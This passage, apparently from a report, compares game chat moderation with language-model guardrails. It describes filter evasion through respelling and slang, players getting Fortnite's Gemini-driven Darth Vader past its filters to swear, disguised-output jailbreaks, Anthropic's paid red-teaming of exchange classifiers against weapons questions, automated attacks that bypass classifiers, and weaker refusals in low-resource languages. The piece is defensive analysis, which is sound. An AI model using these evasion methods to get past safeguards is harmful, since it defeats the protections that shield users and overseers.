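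Splitting a word across two messages defeats any filter that judges one message at a time, however good its classifier, because neither message contains the whole word. The researchers therefore recommend judging whole conversations, though they expect this to need much more computing power. For respellings, they recommend patterns, approximate matching and frequently updated lists of slang. These methods might work better than language models and would certainly be cheaper. The language models could then be kept for serious cases such as grooming.

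These 94 users were unusually persistent, so their messages do not show how common evasion is among players in general. Some of the odd spellings may also be accidental, since many Roblox players are still learning to write.

### New words and other places to talk

Normalisation doesn't help when a word isn't on the list. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* reports that nearly 40% of the toxic passages in game fans' posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, contained some form of disguise. The community's own slang and memes accounted for 26% of toxic passages, and sound-alike or look-alike spellings for only 5%. The balance is probably different in English game chat, since misspelling caused most of the ToxBuster misses that its developers examined.

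The otome researchers collected about 320 Chinese and 85 English abusive terms that standard word lists lacked. To catch new terms, they propose a weekly routine in which software picks out unfamiliar words that have become common, a language model judges them in context, and a person reviews the candidates. A term can still circulate for days before it is added to the list. Posts with disguised abuse drew an average of 27 comments, compared with 8 for openly abusive posts. This may mean that filters miss the abuse most people see, or that the most active fans use the most slang.

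In March 2026 Microsoft ran into both respellings and new words on its Discord server for Copilot, its AI assistant. According to Windows Latest's *Microsoft gets tired of Microslop, bans the word on its Discord* (2026), the server blocked every message containing "Microslop", a mocking nickname inspired by the company's enthusiasm for AI. After the site publicised the block, users tried "Microsl0p", with a zero, and the filter let it through. Microsoft stopped many users from posting and hid the message history. PC Gamer's *Microsoft banned the word 'Microslop' in its Copilot Discord server* reports that posting was later possible again, people were using the original word freely, and somebody had suggested "Sloppysoft".

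A single normalisation rule would have caught the zero. To catch "Sloppysoft" in advance, Microsoft would have had to block every word containing "slop", including "slope". Microsoft said spammers had been flooding the server with large blocks of text, and that it had added the word filter temporarily to slow them down. That may well be true, but according to Windows Latest, news of the block also attracted people who wanted to test it. A game company that blocks a harmless joke also risks attracting people who want to test its filter.

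People can also leave the filtered chat entirely. Kaushik and colleagues found Roblox players suggesting voice or video calls and asking for one another's accounts on services such as TikTok and Snapchat. Rachel Hale, a reporter who interviewed parents of children allegedly groomed on Roblox, told the public broadcaster KQED that in many cases the predator made contact on Roblox and then moved the conversation to another platform. Roblox has since made it harder for strangers to make contact. Roblox (2025) announced that, from early January 2026, users would need to pass an age check to chat.

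Letting through the name of another app can matter more for a child's safety than letting through a swear word, because once two people move their conversation to that app, the game company can no longer check what they write.

### Fortnite's Darth Vader

On 16 May 2025 Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to its shooting game Fortnite, so it had to filter a language model's output inside a game. Players could recruit Vader to their squad and talk to him by microphone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his replies, and a voice generator voiced them in a recreation of the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died the year before.

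Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* describes Epic's several layers of protection. Gemini has safety settings that developers can adjust. Epic wrote instructions for the character and added filters to prevent replies that broke its rules. Someone who examined the game's code found prohibitions on romantic and sexual language, politics and other subjects. Epic also turned the conversations off for children unless a parent allowed them.

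Players got past these layers within an hour and a half. PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025) reports that the update went live at 7 a.m. Eastern and that a clip of Vader swearing was circulating by 8:30. The streamer Loserfruit had sworn while asking him about food, and Vader repeated the words, "Freaking, fucking", and told her that such vulgarity was unbecoming.

The model used the swear word to reprimand someone for using it, which may be why its instructions failed to prevent the reply. An output filter should have caught the word anyway. A blocklist that contained only the basic form of the word and matched only whole words would miss the variant ending in "-ing". Epic did not explain which layer failed or why.

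About forty minutes later, another clip appeared in which Vader seemed to say a homophobic slur that is also British slang for a cigarette. Epic said Vader was replying to a prompt about carcinogens. If so, the model was probably using the word to mean a cigarette, but someone who heard only the clip would not know that.

Epic fixed Darth Vader's swearing within 30 minutes of it happening in the game, according to a company statement quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (2025). Because Epic controlled the character, one change applied to every Vader in every match. A game company can't correct its players' speech this way. But the fix did little to stop players from looking for other things to make him say.

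Players who kept trying to make Vader swear faced a much milder penalty than a ban. He would eventually leave the squad, and they could not recruit him again in that session. Most of them presumably wanted a funny clip and did not mean to hurt anybody. The swearing mainly embarrassed Epic and Disney, though children in the same squad could hear it too.

### What is different about language models

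The Fortnite players wanted to hear the forbidden words, unlike the target of an insult. An insult also has to be readable to its target, and a spelling strange enough to defeat every filter will probably confuse the target too. Someone who gets a language model to write dangerous instructions is usually the person who will read them, and can spend an hour decoding them if necessary. The disguise only has to be readable to the model and this one reader, so far more disguises are possible than the 2,048 spellings of a swear word. The Toontown players who exchanged codes are a closer precedent than players who swear, because both the sender and the recipient wanted the message to arrive.

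Disguising text hinders human readers very little, since most players can read "n00b" as easily as "noob", but it can make a language model much less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, using two forms of disguise that attackers had developed. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Guessing among the four options would give about 25%.

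The lost accuracy protects against dangerous instructions but not against insults. A misspelled insult still hurts, but a recipe with a mistake in it may not work, and someone who had to ask for the recipe may not be able to find the mistake.

Newer models lose much less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 attacks on several Claude models and found that the small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. Accuracy still fell more on questions that required more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40%, so the loss may continue to hinder attackers for longer on complicated projects than on single questions. The main tests covered only Anthropic's models and used harmless biology questions as a substitute for dangerous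 ones. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which may lose even less.

Attackers can also automate their attempts. If a guardrail stops 99.99% of them, an attacker needs 10,000 attempts on average before one succeeds. That would take a person about 83 hours at 30 seconds per attempt, but a program sending one per second would need less than three. A program could also send thousands of respelled insults in a game, but the targeted player would leave before most of them were sent.

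The calculation is only a rough guide, because it treats attempts as independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will need fewer attempts, but an approach that the guardrail reliably detects will fail however often somebody repeats it.

### Exchange classifiers

Exchange classifiers, which evaluate a reply together with its prompt, make disguise harder. If the prompt includes instructions for disguising the answer, the classifier can use them to interpret that answer. Cunningham and colleagues also found that requests a prompt classifier had missed often became recognisable once the model began to reply.

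The classifier still has to interpret the disguised text, and a large model may be able to do this when a small one cannot. To save money, companies normally use a smaller model for the classifier than the one it protects. In Anthropic's first test of the design, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 3.5 guarded Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic compared this design with the older one, which had separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply, by paying people to attack both, a practice called red-teaming. Each participant received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and tried to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. The top reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

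Language models graded the answers against checklists based on what a model without guardrails had written. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. Anthropic tested two later systems in much the same way. Both also judge the prompt and the reply together.

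| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by attackers | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then larger exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

Attackers found serious failures in the single exchange classifier less than half as often per query as in the older design. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the participants' estimates. One attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

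Two failures are very few to base a rate on. At the older design's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four failures. If the two designs were equally strong, the exchange classifier would still do at least this well by chance about one time in four. The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference, because in earlier work robustness had depended mainly on the classifiers.

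The later systems strengthen the case. The three systems that judge whole exchanges had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, and a split that favourable would happen by chance only about one time in 22. But Anthropic also used newer classifiers in the later systems, replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards, so reading the prompt and reply together may account for only part of the improvement.

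All the questions concerned weapons, so the results may not apply to other harms, such as encouragement of self-harm. The results also come mostly from people working by hand. People attacking the final system made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or one every 32 seconds. Experts outside the reward programme found strategies that worked across the questions against the cascade of two exchange classifiers, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

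Zhu and colleagues later found that an automated attack could get 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the classifiers Anthropic was using, while the models lost less than 5% of their accuracy. They conclude that developers should not count on lost accuracy to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. An automated attack may have many queries blocked before it succeeds, though, which gives the company a chance to notice and suspend the account.

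## One filter for many languages and cultures

Online games often put people from several countries into one match, so the same filter may have to check English, German and Arabic within a minute. This can go wrong in three ways. The same letters can spell an insult in one language and an ordinary word in another. The filter can detect abuse less reliably in some languages, so players who write insults in those languages may not need to disguise them. And people in different places can understand a message perfectly and still disagree about whether it is offensive. Better training data helps with weak detection, but it cannot settle a disagreement about what the rules should be.

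### Words that belong to two languages

"Con" is a vulgar French word for an idiot and the Spanish word for "with". "Retard" is a slur in English and means "delay" in French, so a French player apologising for being late may type it. "Bite" is an ordinary verb in English and a vulgar word for the penis in French. Matching only whole words doesn't help, because each word is spelled the same in both languages.

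A blocklist entry can be almost useless when the word is an insult in one language but common and harmless in another. Suppose French and Spanish players write the same number of words in a game. Spanish players use "con" once in 100 words, and French players use it as an insult once in 5,000. The filter blocks 50 harmless Spanish uses for every French insult, so 98% of its matches are wrong.

A filter can identify the language of each message first and apply only that language's list, but if it mistakes one Spanish line in twenty for French, it still blocks 2.5 innocent Spanish lines for every French insult. Short lines make such mistakes likely. When Ubisoft ran a language identifier on a week of chat from two of its games, it found that about 80% was in English, followed by French, German, Japanese, Portuguese and Russian. *Unified Game Moderation* warns that the identifier becomes less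 accurate as texts get shorter, so these shares are approximate. Players also mix languages, and a line such as "gg con" contains very little evidence of which language it is in.

This problem affects language models mainly where developers use word lists or ban tokens. A model's reply is usually long enough to show which language it is in, and a classifier that reads whole sentences can learn both meanings of "con". A token ban applies regardless of meaning, so banning "con" would also interfere with Spanish.

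### Weaker detection outside English

Filters work best in languages with many labelled examples, and most labelled examples are in English. To extend ToxBuster to other languages, Ubisoft took 15 public datasets of social media posts that people had already labelled. The language model GPT-4o-mini relabelled the posts with Ubisoft's categories, and the developers kept only those on which the model and the original labellers agreed about whether the text was toxic. This saved a lot of expensive human work, but it also removed the doubtful cases, on which communities probably differ most.

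On real game chat in French, German, Portuguese and Russian, the new model's macro F1 ranged from 33% to 59%. The German score was higher than the English benchmark of 45%, but the two are only roughly comparable, because one person per language checked 450 lines, which the developers had chosen to include plenty of the rare kinds of abuse. The spread among the four languages still suggests that how well the model protects players depends quite a lot on their language.

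An earlier experiment with League of Legends shows which parts of a classifier still work in another region. In *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games*, Blackburn and Kwak (2014) trained a classifier to predict whether players judging cases in the game's Tribunal would punish or pardon the accused. It used 534 features drawn from chat, reports and match performance. The most informative feature was the average pleasantness of the accused player's words, scored using a list of English words that Americans had rated.

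Blackburn and Kwak trained the classifier on North American cases and tested it on Western European ones. It predicted verdicts less well than it did on North American cases, but it was just as good at finding cases that reviewers would pardon by an overwhelming majority. English is common in European matches, and more than 99% of the cases there contained at least one word from the list. English words rarely appear in Korean chat, so the most informative feature would have been useless there. Features such as the number of reports would still have worked, because they don't depend on language.

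#### Roblox in Arabic

In September 2025, Roblox dealt with weak detection by disabling in-game chat across Arabic-speaking countries in the Middle East, after talks with regulators who were worried about child safety. The National's *Roblox suspends in-game chat in Middle East* (2025) lists twelve places, including Saudi Arabia, Iraq and the United Arab Emirates. The suspension covered all users there, so even a child in Dubai who types only English lost chat.

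Matt Kaufman, Roblox's safety chief, said in The National's *Roblox expands child safety controls but Middle East chat remains off* (2026) that the difficulty is greatest in the last layer of Roblox's three-part filter, where large language models assess what users intend over time. He wanted models that understand both formal Arabic and colloquial Arabic, "the way children actually speak day-to-day". Books and news mostly use formal Arabic, while people chat in dialects that differ considerably between countries and have no fixed spelling.

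Many Arabic speakers also type in Latin letters and use digits for sounds that the Latin alphabet lacks. "Habibi" ("my dear") may appear as "7abibi". A filter that normalises text for English may turn the 7 into a t and produce "tabibi" ("my doctor"). This example is harmless, but the same rule would garble a threat just as easily.

In June 2026 Roblox gave an Emirati newspaper seven reasons for keeping chat off in most of the region. Four were technical, two concerned safety and one was regulatory. The technical reasons included the number of dialects and differences in cultural context, according to *حسابات جديدة للأطفال تربط المحتوى والتواصل بالعمر الحقيقي* (إبراهيم, 2026).

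Mohamed El Sheakh, who runs Roblox's business in the region, said that chat would stay off until Arabic moderation came closer to the English standard, which includes the 98% detection rate for personal information. In PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox says "chat will remain off in the majority of the Middle East"* (2026), he gave no date and no detection rate for Arabic, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap is. Al Shouk reported on 22 November 2026 that chat was still disabled entirely in the UAE.

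Switching chat off is like using a filter that blocks every message, harmful or harmless. A game can do this because people can still play without typing. A chatbot can't work without text, so an AI company whose guardrail is weak in Arabic has to accept the weakness, fix it or withdraw the product from Arabic speakers.

### Harmful requests in 23 languages

Language models have a similar gap. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested how often three open models refuse harmful requests in 23 languages. They work at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, and Roblox is following the university's work on Arabic. They studied refusals that come from the models' training, but their explanation applies to guardrails too.

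The test covered 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The ten high-resource languages, which include English, Russian and Japanese, each make up more than 1% of it. The seven medium-resource languages, which include Arabic, Hindi and Korean, each make up 0.1% to 1%. The six low-resource languages are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Each language had 572 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones.

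| Model | Harmful prompts refused, high-resource languages | Harmful prompts refused, low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 43.9% |

The average for medium-resource languages was 78.9%. In low-resource languages, the models refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts, so they had not simply become erratic. GPT-4o-mini classified which answers were refusals. Its labels matched human labels on 92.5% of a sample, but it tended to overcount refusals, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

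#### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might answer a harmful Yoruba request because it doesn't recognise the harm, or because it does and fails to refuse. The answer looks the same in both cases, so Aziz and colleagues examined the models' activations. At a middle layer, the activations for the last token of a prompt x form a long list of numbers, h(x). The researchers averaged these lists over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, subtracted the second average from the first, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction, v. The harmfulness score of any prompt is

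s(x) = h(x) · v

which is higher the further the activations point towards the harmful group.

They computed v only from the ten high-resource languages, then applied it to the others. In most languages, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. These included several languages in which the model usually failed to refuse harmful prompts. The models had therefore often distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but answered the harmful ones anyway.

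Scores were lower in low-resource languages. Suppose that harmful English prompts score about 8, harmless ones score about 2, and a model tends to refuse above 5. If harmful Yoruba prompts score about 4 and harmless ones about 0, the two groups are still easy to separate, but hardly any harmful prompt reaches 5. The models had no explicit threshold for refusal, but they behaved roughly as if they did. When the researchers removed the direction v from the activations, refusals of harmful prompts in high-resource languages almost disappeared in Qwen and fell below 15% in the other two models. Adding v made the models refuse more low-resource prompts, but they needed a larger amount of it than in English or German.

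This suggests a simple repair. A developer can set a lower threshold for Yoruba instead of training the model to recognize harm all over again in that language. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on activations from the high-resource languages and adjusted its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. While the model answers, the software adds the harmfulness direction if the classifier labels the prompt harmful and removes it otherwise.

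The researchers measured the result by subtracting the refusal rate for harmless prompts from the rate for harmful ones. In low-resource languages, the unmodified models averaged a difference of 34.1 points (43.9 − 9.8), and the repair raised it to 54.5. Two existing methods that adjust activations scored 33.6 and 6.8 with the same data, so one did about as well as no repair and the other did much worse.

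The repair has limits. The models still failed to refuse some prompts after the researchers added the direction, and no threshold will help where a model separates harmful from harmless prompts poorly. On two other multilingual safety tests, MultiJail and IndoSafety, the best classifier built the same way for Gemma reached balanced accuracies of 93% and 90%, while one for Llama reached 77% and 71%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of harmful and harmless prompts judged correctly, so guessing gives 50%. All three models are small compared with the leading ones of 2026, which may have a smaller gap.

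Developers who use a separate guardrail should check its threshold in each language. If a company sets one threshold on English traffic and the guardrail's scores are lower in Amharic, it will miss more harmful text in Amharic even if it ranks Amharic texts as well as English ones. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two examples of each kind often improved their classifier, but confirming a low false positive rate takes far more examples. With 32 harmless examples, a single mistake makes the measured rate 3%. If the true rate is 0.1%, a developer would have to check 1,000 harmless texts in the language to find one mistake on average.

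#### Dialects

A single threshold for Arabic might still fail many Arabic speakers. The study treats Arabic as one language and classes it as medium-resource based on its share of web pages, but those pages may not resemble what children in Baghdad or Beirut type to their friends.

A filter can also block too much text written in a dialect, as the word list for C4 did with African American English. A classifier can learn the same bias if the people who label its training data don't speak the dialect and mark its everyday words as abuse. Asking speakers of the dialect to label the text helps. The developer also has to measure false positives for each dialect separately.

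### Disagreement about what is offensive

Even fluent reviewers may judge the same behaviour differently. The best evidence from games comes from the League of Legends Tribunal, which Riot ran separately in each region. *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (Kwak, Blackburn and Han, 2015) compared 1.46 million Tribunal cases from North America, Western Europe and South Korea. It separated verbal offences from sabotage, such as dying on purpose to help the other team.

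| | South Korea | North America | Western Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of verbal offences that ended in a pardon | 17.1% | 14.3% | 9.7% |
| Sabotage reports that an overwhelming majority voted to punish | 48% | 27% | 24% |

Korean reviewers were more lenient about insults and more united against sabotage. Kwak and colleagues had predicted both, because they think Korean culture gives more weight to the group's success. They also mention *wang-tta*, isolating and bullying the worst player among one's peers, which may lead reviewers to sympathise with someone who shouts at a weak teammate.

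This explanation fits Korea better than it fits the other regions. Kwak and colleagues describe both North America and Western Europe as individualistic, yet their pardon rates differ by 4.6 points, compared with 2.8 points between Korea and North America. Something besides collectivism must be involved. Language may be part of it, because Western European cases contained chat in several languages, and Blackburn and Kwak point out that reviewers did not have to know any particular one.

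Reviewers also judged only cases from their own region. If Western European players wrote worse insults, reviewers there would have pardoned fewer players even if they were no stricter than reviewers elsewhere. A better test would give reviewers in all three regions translations of the same cases. Still, a classifier trained on one region's verdicts will learn that region's standard along with its players' habits, and the developer may not notice that it has chosen a standard.

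#### Political keywords in Chinese games

In China, the state influences what games block. Someone who tried to register as "Xi Jinping" in a Chinese version of the running game Temple Run 2 received a message that the name did not comply with regulations. *Keyword Censorship in Chinese Mobile Games* (2017), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, covers more than 200 games and more than 180,000 blocked keywords, which the games used to filter chat and usernames.

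Political terms were a minority of the keywords. In a random sample of 7,000, about 51% concerned social matters such as gambling, illicit goods and rival companies, while 15% were political and another 7% referred to people such as officials and dissidents. Lantern, which makes software for getting around internet censorship, reported these figures in its summary of the study.

The government doesn't seem to hand companies a standard list. The researchers tested whether lists were more similar when the companies were in the same place, when the games were of the same genre or when regulators had approved the games around the same time. Only a shared developer or publisher consistently predicted similarity. Companies must submit their lists to regulators but have some freedom over what to put on them. Citizen Lab also reports that a company can be fined or lose its licence for failing to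 control content, so a cautious company has good reason to block too much.

#### How a list reaches other players

The researchers found codes from one file format in files of another, where they served no purpose, and traced some odd formatting to a keyword list that had leaked from the Chinese chat service QQ in 2004. Lantern summarises this as evidence that developers had copied lists from one another through informal channels. A word on one chat company's list in 2004 could therefore still block a username in another company's game more than ten years later.

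The games stored their keyword lists inside the apps, which is how the researchers could study them. By Lantern's count, their first experiment alone found 132 lists in 113 games. If a developer sells the same app in another country without switching the list off, players there get the list too. One country's rules can also reach players elsewhere if players from two countries share a chat channel and the company applies the stricter country's rules to everyone in it. The study covers the Chinese market, so although it shows how filtering could spread to other countries, it doesn't establish that this has happened.

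Word lists for AI products have spread in similar ways. Google's researchers applied Shutterstock's list of obscenities to C4, and GitHub built Copilot's list into a product that programmers use in many countries. Trained refusals can spread too. A company that builds a chatbot on another developer's open model also gets that developer's judgements about what to refuse, which are much harder to find and remove than entries on a list.

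### Roblox Guard 1.0

One way to handle different rules is to give them to the filter each time it runs instead of building them in. Roblox did this with Roblox Guard 1.0, the guardrail for language models that Nandwana and colleagues built. The guardrail receives a description of the rules, the user's prompt and, if there is one, the language model's reply, and decides whether the text breaks those rules. A company can use the same guardrail for adults and children, and change only the rules so that adults can talk about dating and children can't.

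This applies experience from games directly to language models, because much of the material came from Roblox's rules for its own platform. Those rules have 25 categories, including some that most guardrails lack, such as asking for donations or directing users to another platform.

The developers started from Llama 3.1 8B and trained it on 384,233 examples. About 55% came from three public datasets. They made the rest in three steps:

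1. A language model read Roblox's policy and wrote prompts designed to provoke violations.
2. Three other models answered the prompts.
3. Further models judged whether the answers broke the rules.

They kept each public dataset's own categories instead of forcing them into one scheme, so that the guardrail would learn to apply whatever rules it was given. They also added written reasoning to many examples and varied the order in which the guardrail had to give its reasoning, verdict and category.

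For testing, Roblox staff attacked a language model and collected 2,872 prompts with the model's replies. Three policy experts labelled each pair, and at least two had to agree on a label. The table compares F1 scores on this test and on two public ones, Toxic Chat and OpenAI's moderation test. Toxic Chat consists of real prompts to chatbots, and OpenAI's test covers broad categories such as hate and violence.

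| Guardrail | Roblox's own test | Toxic Chat | OpenAI's moderation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 79.6% | 79.1% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% | 68.1% | 70.4% |
| ShieldGemma | 55.5% | 70.2% | 82.1% |
| BingoGuard | 25.9% | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| NemoGuard | 23.6% | 59.5% | 77.0% |
| WildGuard | 15.1% | 70.8% | 72.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.5% | 50.9% | 79.4% |

Roblox Guard had the highest score by a wide margin on Roblox's test and the lowest on OpenAI's. The high score is weak evidence that it can apply an unfamiliar policy, because its developers had made 45% of its training examples from the policy used in that test. When they trained a version without those examples, its score on Roblox's test fell to 20.3%, even though it was still given the rules. Another company with equally unusual rules might therefore get a result closer to 20% than to 80% unless it also made training examples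 from its own rules. The score on Toxic Chat is better evidence of flexibility because the guardrail had not trained on that dataset, though the dataset covers more familiar kinds of harm.

Roblox Guard mainly addresses one of the three language problems, disagreement about the rules, and only after somebody has written the rules down. If Korean and European players want insults treated differently, a company can write two policies, but the guardrail can't determine which one applies when they play together. Words that belong to two languages should cause it little trouble in languages it handles well, because it processes them in context.

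It doesn't specifically address weak detection. Nandwana and colleagues report no results by language, and they started from Llama 3.1 8B, the same model whose refusals of harmful prompts fell from 83.5% to 32.5% in the tests by Aziz and colleagues. Further training may have changed that, but a policy written for Iraq would be of little use to a guardrail that can't follow Iraqi chat. Even in English, the published test barely covers some of the rules on which countries differ most, with 81 examples involving political figures and none in the category for religious content.

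## What to do after a match: mask, rewrite, refuse or punish

A game can identify an abusive message correctly and still respond badly. Masking it with hash marks may hide a useful warning from teammates, blocking it silently may leave the sender wondering why nobody answers, and a ban may punish someone who lost their temper once. The response also determines how much a wrong flag harms a player, from a few masked letters to a lost account.

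### What games do with a flagged message

| Response | What the sender learns | What other players see |
|---|---|---|
| Masking with symbols | Which words the filter blocks | A gap, whose contents they can often guess |
| Dropping the message | That it didn't go through, if the game shows a notice | Nothing |
| Comic replacement | Which words the filter replaces | A joke where the swear word was |
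| Rewriting | Which words to avoid, and what to write instead | A cleaner sentence, perhaps with a notice |
| Warning | That they broke a rule | Usually nothing |
| Mute, time-out or message limit | That abuse costs them the use of chat | Fewer messages, perhaps with a notice |
| Ban | That abuse costs them the game, perhaps with a reason | One player fewer |
| Limits on who may talk to whom | Nothing about their own messages | Fewer messages from strangers |

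Masking often hides little, because players can guess a swear word from its first letter and the number of asterisks. World of Warcraft used to mask words this way, then began blocking the whole message. The sender now gets a notice that the message "contained reserved words", according to GGRecon's *World Of Warcraft Now Blocks Any Censored Messages From Sending*. The notice doesn't identify the words, so a player whose innocent message is blocked has to guess which ones caused it.

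The official forum of Guild Wars 2, an online fantasy game, replaced swear words with "kitten". Albert, who collected case studies of how game developers reduce abuse, thought this worked unusually well. Readers could still follow the sentence and sense the writer's anger, but it is hard to stay furious at someone who calls you a "kittening motherkittener". Albert had never seen anyone on the forum try to get around the filter. This is one observer's impression, without before-and-after figures, and players have less time to enjoy the joke in the middle of a fight than on a forum.

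In March 2026, Roblox began rewriting messages to keep their useful part. In the company's example, a player types "Watch out! There's a fkng monster on your ahhh!" The player's friend would previously have seen only hash marks, but should now see a clean version of the warning. The game notifies everyone in the chat that it has rephrased the message, and Roblox still counts the original as a violation. So far it rewrites only profanity. A phone number, for example, can't be rephrased to make it acceptable and still be useful to the recipient.

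Roblox admits that it won't always rephrase messages perfectly. Mistakes matter more in rewriting than in masking, because hash marks show that something is missing, while a bad rewrite gives the other players a complete sentence that the sender didn't mean.

In late 2022, Riot combined several responses in League of Legends. When its software detects the worst kinds of abuse, it stops the message, mutes the sender and shows all players that it has done so. Dinh (2023), in */dev*, reports that players then agreed more that Riot's systems protected their games (up 7%) and that its efforts discouraged bad behaviour (up 9%). But Riot had also introduced new classifiers that let it act on more than 15 times as much abusive text, so we can't tell from the surveys whether the public notice made any difference.

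#### Limits on who may talk

Companies can also reduce abuse by deciding in advance who may talk to whom. Since January 2026, Roblox users have had to pass an age check before they can chat. They can then chat in-game only with users in similar age groups and with contacts on a list called Trusted Connections. This limits some contact between adults and children even if the filter can't recognise grooming, but it doesn't stop people of the same age from insulting each other.

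Riot tested a milder limit in League of Legends by making chat with the opposing team optional. Players without it could still coordinate with their own team. Jeffrey Lin, who led Riot's work on player behaviour, reported a significant decrease in offensive language, obscenity and negative attitudes in a talk summarised by Cummings (2013, in *GDC*). The share of matches without any chat stayed at 46–47%, so abuse didn't fall simply because more matches were silent.

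### Do warnings and penalties change behaviour?

Roblox introduced real-time warnings in May 2025. In experiments that year, notifications and time-outs in text chat reduced filtered messages by 5% and penalties resulting from abuse reports by 6%. Roblox doesn't say how many users took part, how it chose the comparison group or how long the effect lasted.

It also tested warnings and time-outs together, so the figures don't show what the warnings achieved alone. Players in a time-out can't send messages for the filter to block, which could account for part of the 5%. Players might also have learned spellings that the filter misses, but the 6% drop is some evidence against this, because players can still report disguised insults.

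#### Riot's experiments

Riot's researchers classified chat from thousands of League of Legends matches a day as positive, neutral or negative. Scientific American's *Can a Video Game Company Tame Toxic Behavior?* reports that about 1% of players were consistently abusive, but they produced only about 5% of the abuse. Most of the abuse came from players who usually behaved well, so banning all the consistently abusive ones would have left about 95% of it.

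Such people can make abuse seem common even if each of them rarely offends. If each of a player's four teammates has a 1% chance of lashing out in a match, the chance of meeting at least one outburst in n matches is

1 − 0.99^(4n)

After 17 matches, this is about 50%.

In late 2012, Riot tried to influence these players before they offended. It wrote 24 short messages and varied their colour and timing, which gave 216 conditions to compare with a control group that saw none. A red warning that teammates play worse after harassment reduced offensive language by 11% and verbal abuse by 6.2%. The same warning had much less effect in white. But when Riot asked in red who would be the most sportsmanlike player, every measure of abuse rose.

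Riot released only a few of these results, which makes them hard to assess. If none of 216 conditions had a real effect, about 11 would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Lin concluded that the improvements were too small and short-lived to change the game's culture.

Another experiment limited how many messages an offender could send. Players started with a small allowance that grew over time, so they had to choose between insulting teammates and coordinating with them. Riot's *Restricted Chat Experiment Results!* (2013) reports that when Riot combined this limit with temporary bans, 15% fewer players returned to the Tribunal within a month. Players who completed their restriction received up to 20% fewer reports. But they may have been the offenders most willing to change, and 20% was the maximum, so the typical reduction was probably smaller.

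Riot at first banned players with little explanation. It then introduced "reform cards", which showed the offending chat and the Tribunal's judgement. Later, an automated system delivered the evidence within minutes instead of days or weeks.

| What punished players received | Share who avoided another penalty |
|---|---|
| The type of offence only | 50% |
| Detailed evidence, after a delay | 65% or 70% |
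| Detailed evidence, within minutes | 92% |

The middle figure is 70% in Scientific American and 65% in MIT Technology Review's *A Video-Game Algorithm to Solve Online Abuse* (2015). Both rely on Lin's account.

These figures suggest that quick, specific feedback helps, but the true effect may be smaller. The accounts describe one system replacing another, and players were not randomly assigned to different kinds of feedback. An automated system might catch more people after a single bad match, many of whom would have behaved well afterwards anyway. "Reformed" also counts any player who received no further penalty, including those who offended again without being caught. If half of all punished players offended again and the system caught 40% of them, the measured reform rate would be 80%.

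Ten years later, Riot still preferred quick feedback to severe penalties for most players. In Twogpedia's *Riot Games Reveals Details of Punishment System* (2025), the company's lead gameplay designer says harsher penalties had not meaningfully changed how often people offended. Fewer than 10% reoffended after a penalty. Some players also evaded bans by switching to another account or buying a new one.

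Riot nevertheless made its penalties harsher in 2026. From update 26.5, severe abuse such as hate speech or threats of violence can lead to a ban from the game, where previously it led only to a ban from chat. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier findings, because a ban can protect other players without reforming the abuser. Riot explained in a */dev* post that players felt it was wrong to see abusers immediately join another match, and that the company was now confident in its detection.

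That confidence matters a great deal when the penalty is a ban. In 2015 Lin gave Riot's false positive rate as 1 in 5,000 but didn't make clear what that was a share of. If it meant one penalty in 5,000, very few players were wrongly penalised. If it meant one in 5,000 of the 27 million people who played each day, the system wrongly penalised about 5,400 players a day.

### What players want

Romhányi asked 28 players aged 18 to 22 what AI should do about abuse as it happens. They discussed this in five groups at a Californian university between August and October 2025. Most distrusted AI moderation. They had seen it block innocent messages, doubted that it could tell banter from harassment, and wanted people to make the final decisions.

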